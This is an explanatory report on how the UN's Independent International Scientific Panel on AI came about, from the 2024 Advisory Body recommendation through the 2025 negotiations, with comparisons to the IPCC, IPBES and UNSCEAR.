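# The UN scientific panel on AI: from the 2024 recommendation to the Independent International Scientific Panel

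## Scientific assessment panels and how the United Nations creates them

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body of 40 experts who report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties at which the Panel presents its report. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of advisers to the UN Secretary-General, had recommended such a panel in September 2024, but the Assembly changed much of its proposal.

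Both the advisers and the governments had precedents to draw on. Since the 1950s, the UN and its member states have set up expert bodies on nuclear fallout, climate change and species loss. Most of the arguments about the AI Panel repeat earlier arguments about those bodies.

### What a scientific assessment is

In a scientific assessment, a group of experts judges what existing research establishes about a question that governments face. IPBES (2018), the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, sets out the usual limits in its guide for authors. The experts do no new primary research, though they may re-analyse data, run existing models and point out gaps for others to fill. They also rate their confidence in each finding by the quality, quantity and consistency of the evidence, so that readers can tell a settled result from one that rests on a few studies.

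Assessing evidence is separate from reaching agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming consensus, which is general agreement among experts that builds as rigorous evidence accumulates. A panel can synthesise evidence on a question that still divides the field, provided it reports the disagreement. Before the Panel existed, Bommasani found no working process for forming consensus on AI policy, and rated the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, as the best synthesis available.

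According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its analysis is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Such analysis gives evidence that bears on policy choices without recommending which to make. A climate assessment can estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions and what it would cost, for example, and leave governments to decide whether to levy one. The IPCC's rulebook has a similar formula, "neutral with respect to policy". Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, give the reason for the restraint: a panel that prescribes solutions risks its scientific credibility and gets drawn into global politics. The line is hard to hold in practice, since experts who decide which risks to cover or which options to cost are already steering their readers' attention. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025),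 in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, concede that scientific knowledge is never neutral, but still think that independent experts can diagnose a problem without advising on the cure. (Velasco works for the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat.)

### How the IPCC produces a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the model people most often have in mind when they discuss a panel on AI. Its members are 195 governments. Scientists write the reports, and the governments have a say at the beginning, middle and end of the process.

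According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, work on a report starts with a meeting of nominated experts, who draft an outline to set its scope. The member governments then decide whether the report should go ahead and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. The outline consists of chapter titles and short indicative points. Governments haggle over its wording because, according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, this is their opportunity to define the report's mandate and suggest the questions it should answer.

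Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The Bureau, a committee of the IPCC's scientific leaders, chooses among the nominees, considering expertise, gender and region. The authors write a first draft from the published literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work, though they can also use government and industry reports. Outside experts comment on this draft, and the authors must consider every comment. They then write a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Experts and governments review both. Governments comment once more on the final version of the summary, and the IPCC eventually publishes all the review comments with the authors' replies.

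The last step is endorsement, which the IPCC gives at several levels. The IPCC (2024) reserves "approval" for the summary, which government delegates go through line by line until they agree. Because the IPCC works by consensus, a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The authors attend to make sure that each change stays consistent with the underlying report. The full report gets only "acceptance", which means that governments recognise it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating its text, so the scientists keep control of the chapters.

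An IPCC assessment cycle now takes six to seven years. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable, the first cycle took less than two years, from November 1988 to August 1990. The fifth took over six and a half, and the sixth, which ran through the Covid-19 pandemic and produced an unprecedented number of reports, took almost seven and a half. The seventh began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when its three main reports should appear. Some want all three in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, say that developing countries need longer to prepare and review the reports. Six sessions in a row ended without an agreed timetable. On 4 December 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), governments passed a budget for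 2027 and put off the timetable again, to March. Drafting has continued throughout, but the dispute shows that governments that control a panel's calendar can leave its deadlines unsettled for years.

### Two other models: biodiversity and atomic radiation

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012, modelling it largely on the IPCC. Its more than 130 member governments choose the topics and approve the scope and summary. Under IPBES rules, about 80 per cent of the experts selected should be government nominees. The platform accepts a broader range of knowledge than the IPCC, and its authors may draw on indigenous and local knowledge as well as research. It is also faster than the IPCC. Member governments launched its global assessment in 2016 and approved the *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report*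 in 2019. Pouget and colleagues describe the governments' scrutiny as typically lighter than at the IPCC, although the platform's guide also provides for line-by-line approval.

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is older and much smaller. The General Assembly created it in 1955, and 31 member states supply its experts. Governments provide data and review drafts, but they do not approve the reports, which go directly to the Assembly. The committee does not set safety standards or assess the economics of nuclear power. But the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, credits the committee's first two reports, published in 1958 and 1962, with providing the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

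### Legitimacy and credibility

In June 2026, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the dilemma behind these designs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A panel needs political legitimacy, which governments grant to bodies that respond to their priorities and reflect their different circumstances. It also needs scientific credibility, which comes from sound method, independence and the freedom to publish findings that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages that credibility, but if a panel has no connection to governments, policymakers may find its work irrelevant.

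There is evidence for both dangers. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise, and Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* treats line-by-line approval as the IPCC's most serious independence problem, ahead of funding. As an example of the other danger, Velasco and colleagues cite an international assessment of agricultural science by more than 400 experts, which ran from 2005 to 2008. Its reports criticised industrial agriculture, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the result despite the rigour of the work.

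Yet some assessments have been influential without government approval, including those of the radiation committee and the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and the UN later drew on. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the radiation committee's arrangement would work for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids economic questions, whereas AI changes quickly and is closely tied to trade and security. They proposed that the UN run a slow, broad assessment with governments closely involved, while independent scientists hosted outside the UN report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems.

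*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) instead seeks this balance within one institution. Independent experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 states would approve it. The council could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds majority, so a single government could not block a sentence, unlike at the IPCC. A state that disagreed on its own could add a footnote.

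### How the UN sets up a panel and pays for it

The Secretary-General, who is the UN's chief official and heads its permanent staff, the Secretariat, can convene a group of advisers on his own authority, usually for a limited time. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have one vote each, can create a standing body by passing a resolution. Velasco and colleagues write that a panel created by the Assembly gains a mandate from the whole membership, permanence, and often a place in the UN's budget, but that the Assembly can take years to respond to a new problem.

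The Assembly passes most resolutions, including resolution 79/325, without a vote. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the text passes. UN documents often call this consensus, but a government with serious reservations may let a text through and then explain in a speech what it dislikes. In a recorded vote, the official record lists which countries voted for, voted against or abstained. Ordinary matters need a simple majority of those voting for or against, and the most important questions need two thirds. Neither procedure obliges a government to act on what a panel finds, and AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, a think-tank commentary, counts this lack of enforcement among the UN's main weaknesses in the field.

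Money for a panel can come from the regular budget or from voluntary contributions. The regular budget consists of dues that every member state must pay, and the Assembly decides how to spend it. Voluntary contributions are money or services that states, companies or foundations give in addition to these dues, often through a trust fund for one purpose. Resolutions that create new work frequently contain the phrase "within existing resources", which means that the regular budget provides no new money for the task. The Secretariat then has to take staff and funds from other work or look for donors.

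The older panels are funded in different ways, each with drawbacks. UNSCEAR draws on the UN's regular budget, which keeps it stable but small. The IPCC combines support from UN agencies with voluntary contributions and can operate on a larger scale, but it depends on its donors. IPBES relies on a trust fund and must keep raising money, which Velasco and colleagues think may influence its research priorities. The regular budget is not entirely secure either, because the UN relies heavily on dues from a few large contributors, above all the United States.

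### The Advisory Body and the road to the Panel

The Secretary-General's office first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation. António Guterres, then Secretary-General, convened it on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* describes a body of 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They came from government, business and civil society, and their fields ranged from computer science to anthropology and human rights. All served in a personal capacity, so they could not commit their employers or governments.

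The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI worked fast by UN standards. It finished an interim report in under two months, spent five months consulting more than 2,000 people, and wrote its final report in under three months. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report, put a scientific panel first among its recommendations and named the IPCC and the radiation committee as precedents. It expressed what the body's members called a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point. The report was only advice, and creating a standing panel required a decision by the member states, which took almost another year.

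| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | The Secretary-General convenes the Advisory Body |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| 22 September 2024 | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that commits them to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates both through resolution 79/325 |
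| 25 September 2025 | The UN launches the Global Dialogue and opens a call for Panel candidates, which closes on 31 October |
| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members |
| 3 March 2026 | The Panel holds its first meeting and elects as co-chairs the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The Global Dialogue holds its first full session, in Geneva, with the Panel's first report on the agenda |
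| May 2027 | The Global Dialogue meets in New York, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation |

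## The panel recommended in September 2024

The Advisory Body published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. The scientific panel was the first of the report's seven recommendations and takes up about three pages, in paragraphs 86 to 100. Most of the practical detail is in paragraph 99, a tentative outline that uses "could", "would" or "should" with nearly every verb.

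### The problem the panel was meant to solve

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued for a panel partly because companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more about the technology than governments, outside researchers or the public do. It wanted impartial scientific information to correct this imbalance, including information that companies would share with the wider AI community. The field also produces so much material, so quickly, that outsiders struggle to separate hype from reality, and the body thought the resulting confusion benefits the major AI companies at everyone else's expense. It also worried that governments may misjudge one another and lose trust when scientists in different countries exchange little information.

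National or regional assessments could meet some of these needs, but the Advisory Body objected that people from only part of the world might decide what they cover, who pays for them and how they proceed. It also found no global mechanism for coordinating international research initiatives. It examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Those initiatives were mostly political declarations and sets of principles, so the count is only indirect evidence of a gap in scientific assessment.

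In a May 2024 survey, the UN technology envoy's office asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were about 14 kinds of harm from AI, on a scale from one to five. Experts from outside the Western European and Others Group, a UN regional group that includes the United States, were more worried about 12 of the 14. The widest gap concerned wrong information from AI in critical fields such as medicine, where they averaged 3.88 and experts from inside the group averaged 3.53. The Advisory Body concluded that an unrepresentative group could set an agenda that misses the concerns of people whom AI will affect anyway. The differences are small, though, and the organisers recruited largely through their own networks, so the survey is weak evidence about regional opinion in general.

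### What the panel would publish

Recommendation 1 lists three kinds of publication:

- An annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also identify where scientists agree on technology trends and where they need to do more research.
- Quarterly digests of research on how AI could help to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set for 2030. These would concentrate on areas of public interest that may be under-served.
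- Ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks or significant gaps in governance.

That makes at least five publications a year. The digests would cover benefits, and the Advisory Body suggested health care, energy, education, finance, agriculture, climate, trade and employment as fields for close study. Its co-chairs, Carme Artigas and James Manyika, gave the discovery of new materials and the treatment of neglected diseases as more specific examples in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI’s potential for all through global collaboration*.

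There was a political case for giving benefits so much room. Pouget and colleagues had pointed out three weeks earlier that a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries more concerned about missing out on the technology, among which they counted China and France as well as poorer states. They also warned that a broad report would take longer to write and give governments more to disagree about, and that countries such as Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

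The ad hoc reports would have taken the panel close to policy, because experts need some view of what good governance requires to identify a "significant gap" in it. Yet Recommendation 1 and the paragraphs explaining it do not include the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which now limits the Panel's work. The Advisory Body asked for impartiality and credibility but did not say whether the experts could recommend policies.

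### Members, working groups and support

The panel would start with 30 to 50 members from a range of disciplines, serving in a personal capacity and without pay. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* described them as volunteer experts. GZERO's founder, Ian Bremmer, was one of the Advisory Body's rapporteurs. Member states could nominate candidates, and individuals could nominate themselves.

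The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI based this procedure on its own recruitment. According to a slide presentation by the body, its call for experts in August 2023 drew nominees from 128 countries. The Secretary-General then selected the members. The new panel would put more weight on scientific expertise than the Advisory Body had and would need regional and gender diversity, but the proposal set no quotas.

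The panel would run for an initial three to five years, during which its membership could rotate. Any extension would depend on a review by the Secretary-General. Members would meet online, and the full panel would meet in person perhaps twice a year, rotating among cities that host UN organisations, including some in the global South. Members could form working groups on particular themes, add people to these groups as needed, and bring in academic partners and possibly UN agencies. A panel of 40 could therefore draw on many more than 40 people.

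A team from across the UN system would support the panel. Some of its staff would come from agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which handles telecommunications and technical standards, and UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture. The rest would come from a new AI office in the Secretariat, proposed in Recommendation 7. This office would report to the Secretary-General, help recruit the panel's members, and support several of the other proposed bodies. The Advisory Body expected one shared office to have lower overheads than separate ones, and planned to use existing UN staff and resources first. During its consultations, governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. In its press release on the report, the UN AI Advisory Body (2024) described the panel's support only as "a small UN secretariat".

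The last element of paragraph 99 is a steering committee with four jobs:

- to develop a research agenda that includes a range of views and ethical considerations
- to oversee how the panel uses its resources
- to build collaboration with universities and others
- to review the panel's activities and publications

The panel's independence depends heavily on who would sit on this committee and who would choose them, but the Advisory Body specified neither. A committee that the panel elected from its own members would be an ordinary management group, whereas one filled by UN agencies or governments would give outsiders control of the agenda and the money. Under paragraph 99, the panel is to operate independently, "particularly in relation to its findings and conclusions". But a committee can shape a report without altering its findings, for instance by deciding which questions the experts study.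 The Advisory Body also did not say whether the committee's review could delay or block publication.

Elsewhere in the report, the Advisory Body proposed a second steering committee, whose leaders would include the AI office, ITU, UNESCO and UNCTAD (the UN's trade and development body). The committee would speed up the UN's work on all the recommendations, including support for the panel, and check progress every three months. The Advisory Body did not explain how the two committees would divide their work.

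### Three audiences and a "safe harbour"

The panel would gather, condense and explain existing research, and would not necessarily do its own. It would serve three audiences, of which the Advisory Body put the global scientific community first. Basic AI research has moved into private companies, partly because computing power costs so much, raising concerns that financial interests influence it. The body hoped that a panel could encourage more research for the public good at public institutions, but its recommendation included no grants or other funding for this research.

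The second audience was governments and the other UN processes the report proposed. The third was the general public, for whom the panel's reports would be an impartial source of information.

The Advisory Body said the UN would also offer researchers a uniquely trusted "safe harbour" where they could exchange ideas about the state of the art. By this it meant a neutral meeting place for people from countries or companies that might not otherwise deal with each other. A Chinese and an American laboratory, for example, might each be more willing to discuss safety results there than at a meeting called by the other's government. The proposal did not include the conditional protection from liability that "safe harbour" usually means in law, or any rules on confidentiality.

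That omission weakens the plan for reducing the companies' information advantage. Pouget and colleagues noted that much of the most current data on advanced AI and its use is proprietary, and that conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition could influence what companies choose to share. A neutral venue addresses some of the mistrust between countries, but it gives companies little reason to disclose results that could help a competitor or a regulator.

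### Other jobs for the same panel

Recommendation 1 does not contain all of the panel's work. Several other parts of the report depend on it.

The panel's closest link was with the policy dialogue, a twice-yearly UN meeting on AI governance that became the model for the current Global Dialogue. The panel's survey of risks would help set the meeting's agenda, and participants would discuss its reports. The Advisory Body compared this link to the one between the IPCC and the annual UN climate conferences.

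The panel would also send representatives to an AI standards exchange, alongside standards organisations, companies and civil society. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards adopted by three groups of international standards organisations by June 2024, up from 32 in 2021, but found no agreed definitions of common terms such as "fairness" and "transparency". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps. It would consult the panel on technical questions and the policy dialogue on ethical, legal and political ones.

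In a box on open and closed AI systems, the Advisory Body also wanted the panel to coordinate a process for defining degrees of openness. Developers can keep a model entirely in-house, let customers use it through an online service, release its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for download, or publish the training data and code as well. The Advisory Body thought that corporate interests often influence the definition of "open-source AI", and warned of "open-washing", in which a company advertises openness that it does not provide. Coordinating this process goes well beyond summarising research, because the resulting definition could affect how companies market their models and how governments regulate them.

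Two smaller roles concerned institutions that did not exist. The panel could channel scientific advice to a proposed global fund for AI, and it could commission research on when the world might need an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce. The Advisory Body did not recommend such an agency in 2024, but it named possible triggers for one, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems and signs of "superintelligence". It assigned this research to the quarterly digests, even though Recommendation 1 reserves these for the Sustainable Development Goals, so it seems not to have fully worked out the panel's publishing programme. The panel's combined roles also look like a lot of work for a few dozen unpaid people supported by a small office.

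### Why the Advisory Body did not copy the IPCC

In its review of past institutions, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI credited the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, with building the shared knowledge that governments needed before they could agree on policy, and with making cooperation easier. It also listed IPBES and a scientific committee on Antarctica as precedents. But it judged that none of them was perfectly suited to AI and that the UN should not replicate any of them directly. In the paragraphs on the proposed AI panel, it gave almost no reasons beyond the need for a tailored approach.

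Recommendation 1 gives governments no role in approving anything. They would nominate some of the candidates and discuss the finished reports. Judging from the rest of the design, the main reason is speed. The advisory body wanted "timely" information about a fast-moving field, and an annual report leaves no time for the rounds of government approval that the IPCC and IPBES require. The IPCC takes six to seven years over an assessment, and IPBES, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, takes about three.

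An annual report would leave less time for the extensive review of drafts that the long cycles allow, and the Advisory Body did not say how it would be reviewed. Nor did it say how the panel should treat research that has not been peer reviewed, which is hard to avoid in this field. Pouget and colleagues observed that important work on advanced AI often appears outside journals because its authors want it to have an immediate effect.

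They proposed nearly the opposite for the UN, a slow report written jointly with governments, because they thought the UN's advantage lay in bringing governments together. They feared a purely scientific process under the UN would dilute the material on risk and still fail to win the political acceptance that comes from involving every government. They wrote that trying to do everything in one process "risks a muddled outcome that falls short on all scores".

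The Advisory Body proposed much of that combination: annual reports, a broad scope, independent scientists and a place inside the UN. It was betting that governments would accept findings they had not helped to write, because the experts came from every region and the UN had convened them. The radiation committee lends that bet some support. But Pouget and colleagues could reply that the IPCC's influence depends heavily on government involvement, and that officials who spend years on a report get to know the science and each other.

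### What had changed since December 2023

Nine months earlier, the same advisers had been closer to the IPCC model. Their *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023) described seven functions that international AI governance should perform. On 21 December, they presented these as tasks for a potential institution, without choosing one for any of them. The first was to regularly assess where AI was heading and what it would mean.

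| | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A research function led by independent experts, with no institution chosen | A panel of 30 to 50 experts |
| The IPCC | The function would work "in a manner similar to the IPCC" | One precedent among several, and no direct copy |
| Frequency | Findings about every six months | An annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports |
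| Information from companies | Arrangements with companies for access | General encouragement to share |
| Risk | Shared risk assessments, and a scale for rating existing and upcoming models | Risks covered in the annual and ad hoc reports, with no rating of models |
| Review of AI policies | A public review at least every six months | A task for the AI office |

Some of these changes only made the idea more definite. The six-monthly schedule had never fitted well with the comparison to the IPCC, and the final version resolved this in favour of speed. The development digests were new and gave poorer countries a clearer reason to support the panel.

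The other changes took away powers. The interim plan included sorting AI models into four levels of risk, the highest of which was "untenable". If a UN body had given a company's new model that label, governments would have come under heavy pressure to act. The Advisory Body did not explain why it dropped the idea. A likely reason is that rating individual models comes close to monitoring, and people consulted on the interim report said that functions such as monitoring and verification would first need treaties, and that nobody had yet made the case for them.

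The omission of the access arrangements is harder to reconcile with the panel's purpose. In 2023 the UN AI Advisory Body said the assessment process should include agreements with companies on access to information, for research and for spotting new developments early. By September 2024 the imbalance between companies and everyone else had become a leading argument for the panel, yet the recommendation no longer included these agreements, which were the most direct remedy.

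### What the proposal left open

The largest gap was that paragraph 99 explains how people would become candidates but not who would choose among them. The comparison with the Advisory Body suggests the Secretary-General, who had selected that body's members. On that reading, the Secretary-General would appoint the experts as well as oversee their support office and decide whether to renew the panel. But the text does not rule out a vote by the General Assembly. The Advisory Body also did not say which part of the UN should create the panel.

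The Advisory Body gave no budget for the panel either, though it estimated that AI capacity worldwide needed investment of between $350 million and $1 billion a year. It named no source of money for the panel, apart from the hope that the AI office could draw on existing resources. The panel's members would be unpaid, but they would still need staff, travel and translation, and a good deal of all three to publish at least five times a year. Donors, rather than the UN's regular budget, had paid for the Advisory Body itself.

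Other omissions would matter once governments began to negotiate:

- **Conflicts of interest.** The interim report had called for safeguards against them in any global institution. Recommendation 1 has no rule on whether employees of AI companies could serve, or what members would have to disclose.
- **Nationality.** The panel needed regional diversity, but the text sets no limit on how many members could come from one country.
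- **Military AI.** The Advisory Body wanted its AI office to focus on civilian uses. It did not apply that limit to the panel.
- **Leadership.** There is no mention of a chair or co-chairs, or of how the panel would settle disagreements among its members.

There was little time to fill these gaps before governments committed themselves. According to Pouget and colleagues, drafts of the Global Digital Compact already included a scientific panel that would report every year by late August, so governments had largely settled on the idea before the Advisory Body published its design. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes the talks that followed, led by Costa Rica and Spain, as "arduous".

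## The negotiations that redesigned the Panel, 2024 to August 2025

Governments were already negotiating over a scientific panel while the Advisory Body was working on its final report. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) included one in its zero draft, the first full text that diplomats put to governments, on 1 April 2024. The panel would report every six months, drawing on national and regional programmes that watch for new technology, and would give early warnings when necessary. It would also support common definitions of AI and methods of assessing it. The Advisory Body had suggested the same interval in its interim report of December 2023, so the Compact's drafters were probably working from that report. The South Centre (2024), a policy organisation of developing countries, called the proposal timely and described the panel as a global early warning system.

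On 22 September 2024, governments adopted a much less detailed commitment. The Panel was to "promote scientific understanding through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", wording that the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) later repeated. The commitment did not include the six-monthly schedule or the early warnings. Governments had not settled how many members the Panel would have, who would choose them or whether states would have any say over its reports.

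They left all of that to a second negotiation. Its co-facilitators, ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, chaired the meetings and wrote the drafts. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* runs from a first consultation on 17 January 2025 to a fourth revision on 17 July, and includes five readings of the zero draft. The drafts do not show who asked for each change, so the best evidence of what governments wanted is the statements they made during the talks and when they adopted the result.

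### Two opposite starting points

The largest bloc in the talks was the Group of 77 and China (the G77), which represents 134 developing countries. Iraq read out its statements, and Kenya negotiated for it, led by Tony Oweke. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, called for a structure like the IPCC's. Government representatives would form a plenary, and member states would elect a bureau with seats spread fairly across the regions. Independent scientists, nominated and reviewed through a process similar to the IPCC's, would carry out the assessments in working groups.

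The G77 also wanted annual reports, quarterly digests of research and special reports on emerging trends, which was almost exactly the Advisory Body's list, but it added the layer of government that the Advisory Body had left out. It also wanted the panel to be able to commission new studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries, a power the Advisory Body had not clearly given the panel.

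In March the G77 said it wanted several tiers because the Panel had to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, which required defined roles for both states and scientists. A plenary also had a practical attraction for countries with few AI researchers, which could hold a seat in it but could expect little influence over a panel chosen purely for expertise.

European governments, by contrast, emphasized the Panel's independence. Speaking for the EU at the adoption meeting, Denmark said the bloc's priorities had always been the Panel's scientific independence and a Global Dialogue open to more than governments (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2025, an automatic transcript). The United Kingdom wanted members who acted independently of governments and were chosen on merit. A plenary of states and an elected bureau conflicted with those aims because both would give governments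 regular opportunities to pressure the scientists.

Both sides had principled as well as self-interested motives, and both could cite the IPCC. The G77 could note that governments find it hard to disown the IPCC's findings after approving them, while the Europeans could point to its slow negotiations over wording and timetables.

### One selection committee, then two expert committees

The co-facilitators published their elements paper, a list of possible contents for a future draft, on 28 February. They proposed independent experts chosen on merit through open nominations, with a selection committee overseeing the process. The Panel would publish an assessment at least once a year, as well as shorter briefs. It would also study where the technology was heading, warn early of fast-moving developments, and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity to use AI.

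The paper did not specify who would sit on the selection committee. On 14 March the G77 announced that it "strongly rejects" any such committee. Under its own plan, states would elect the bureau and scientists would join on the basis of set criteria, so no selection committee would be needed. The bloc asked for fellowships or training programmes for developing countries, modelled on those of the IPCC and IPBES, and for full openness about funding. It also opposed reviewing the Panel in 2027.

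Five days later the co-facilitators issued the zero draft, which replaced the selection committee with two expert committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, including its two chairs. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight members from each of the UN's five regional groups. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the draft paragraph by paragraph in its response.

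The Expert Committee would have had much more power than the Advisory Committee. It would choose the research topics, set up working groups, name their chairs and oversee everything the Panel published, while the Advisory Committee would "contribute". The co-facilitators were offering states an election only for the weaker body. The compromise was clever, but "contribute" was vague. It could have meant helping to draft, which would have made the 40 elected members extra staff, or commenting on drafts before release, which might have made them a political filter.

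### What business, civil society and academics wanted

Groups outside government had two formal chances to speak, on 18 February and 2 April. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, complains that each lasted only a couple of hours and that governments held the rest of the talks in private. Both sessions came before the first revision, so outsiders had to send their views on the later drafts in writing or through friendly delegations.

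On 4 April, seven civil society organisations and three individual researchers sent the co-facilitators a letter objecting that the zero draft was too centred on governments (Derechos Digitales, *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, 2025). They feared that the Advisory Committee could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings, and pointed out that unpaid experts would have little reason to join a panel that was not truly independent. They wanted members to keep declaring their interests after appointment, rather than only as candidates. Their broadest complaint concerned human rights, which the zero draft mentioned only once, in a paragraph about the Global Dialogue.

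ICC was happier and liked the small Expert Committee, which it thought could keep up with a fast-moving industry. Most of its requests were for limits on the Panel's work. It wanted the Panel to condense existing knowledge, do no new research, and use the work of national AI safety institutes and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. On the task of identifying "model biases", ICC asked what the phrase meant and proposed deleting it. It also wanted scientists from private companies to be eligible, arguing that much of the expertise is there.

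ICC and the G77 took opposing positions on whether the Panel should conduct new research. Limiting the Panel to summarising existing research suits companies, which produce much of the research on advanced AI and decide what to publish. It suits developing countries less well because the summaries will have the same gaps as the literature.

On 2 May, Morse and colleagues published their academic proposal for a council of states alongside the experts. It kept the zero draft's two-body structure but gave the second body to governments, which put it closer to the G77's position than to the EU's.

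The outcomes were mixed:

| Request | From | Result in resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| No new research by the Panel | ICC | Yes, the Panel works from existing research |
| No task of identifying "model biases" | ICC | Yes |
| Use of OECD and safety institute work | ICC | No reference to either |
| Company scientists eligible | ICC | No reserved places and no ban |
| Protection from an elected Advisory Committee | Derechos Digitales | Yes, the committee disappeared |
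| Continuing disclosure of interests | Derechos Digitales | Yes |
| Human rights in the Panel's mandate | Derechos Digitales | No, only among the Dialogue's topics |
| A council of states to approve reports | Morse and colleagues | No |

A "yes" here does not prove that the submission worked. For example, European governments also wanted to keep elected politics out of the Panel, so the civil society groups may have been asking for something that was already likely. Without enough government allies, the groups mostly lost. The contrast is clearest on human rights, which governments accepted as one topic for a discussion forum but left out of the three paragraphs that govern the Panel.

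### Revision 1 and the Plenary on AI

On 15 May the co-facilitators merged the two committees into a single Panel of 40 members and moved the political compromise to the committee that would choose them. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital governance, this Independent Appointment Committee would have 20 members. The Secretary-General would appoint ten, and a new body called the Plenary on AI would elect the other ten from states' nominees.

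This plenary was the closest the G77 came to its IPCC model. It would have been a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, meeting twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel its views. It would also have chosen the date and place of the next Global Dialogue. Unlike the IPCC's plenary, it would not have approved reports or their summaries. But a standing body of governments devoted to AI could have sought more power over time. Its half of the Appointment Committee would also have given states a direct role in choosing the scientists.

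In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the civil society group Global Partners Digital, which works on digital rights, welcomed part of this package. It considered the Appointment Committee an important improvement and supported plans for a Dialogue fully open to outside groups. It apparently preferred a committee half filled by states to a process left to states and the Secretary-General alone.

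Governments discussed Revision 1 on 20, 27 and 28 May. A week later, both the committee and the plenary were gone.

### Revision 2 pleases neither side

The co-facilitators used governments' edits and their own "bridging proposals" in Revision 2, according to its covering letter dated 4 June (United Nations, 2025). They cut the text from 23 numbered paragraphs in the zero draft to 11, and hoped to finish soon after a meeting on 11 June.

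Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* contains the basic selection method kept in the final resolution. The Secretary-General would run an open call and recommend 40 people, and the General Assembly would appoint them. Revision 2 called the recommendation a "closed list", which in an election is a list that voters accept or reject as a whole. That would have stopped governments from replacing individual scientists they disliked. The word "closed" disappeared in the next revision and never returned, so the final resolution does not settle whether the Assembly may alter the list.

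In place of the plenary, the Panel would update the whole General Assembly once a year and hear its views. The G77 had asked for an institution, but the Assembly session would be one item on a crowded agenda, with no permanent membership, chair or programme of its own. The most likely reason for the change is the EU's insistence on independence, although cost may also have mattered, since a new subsidiary body would have needed interpreters and documents twice a year.

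Revision 2 also added a requirement that the Panel's annual report be "non-prescriptive". Revision 1 had required only that it be relevant to policy. No government publicly took credit for the addition, but it suited those that did not want a UN body telling them how to regulate. It conflicted with the hopes of the G77, which had listed governance as one of the Panel's three main themes and wanted the annual reports to identify policy gaps.

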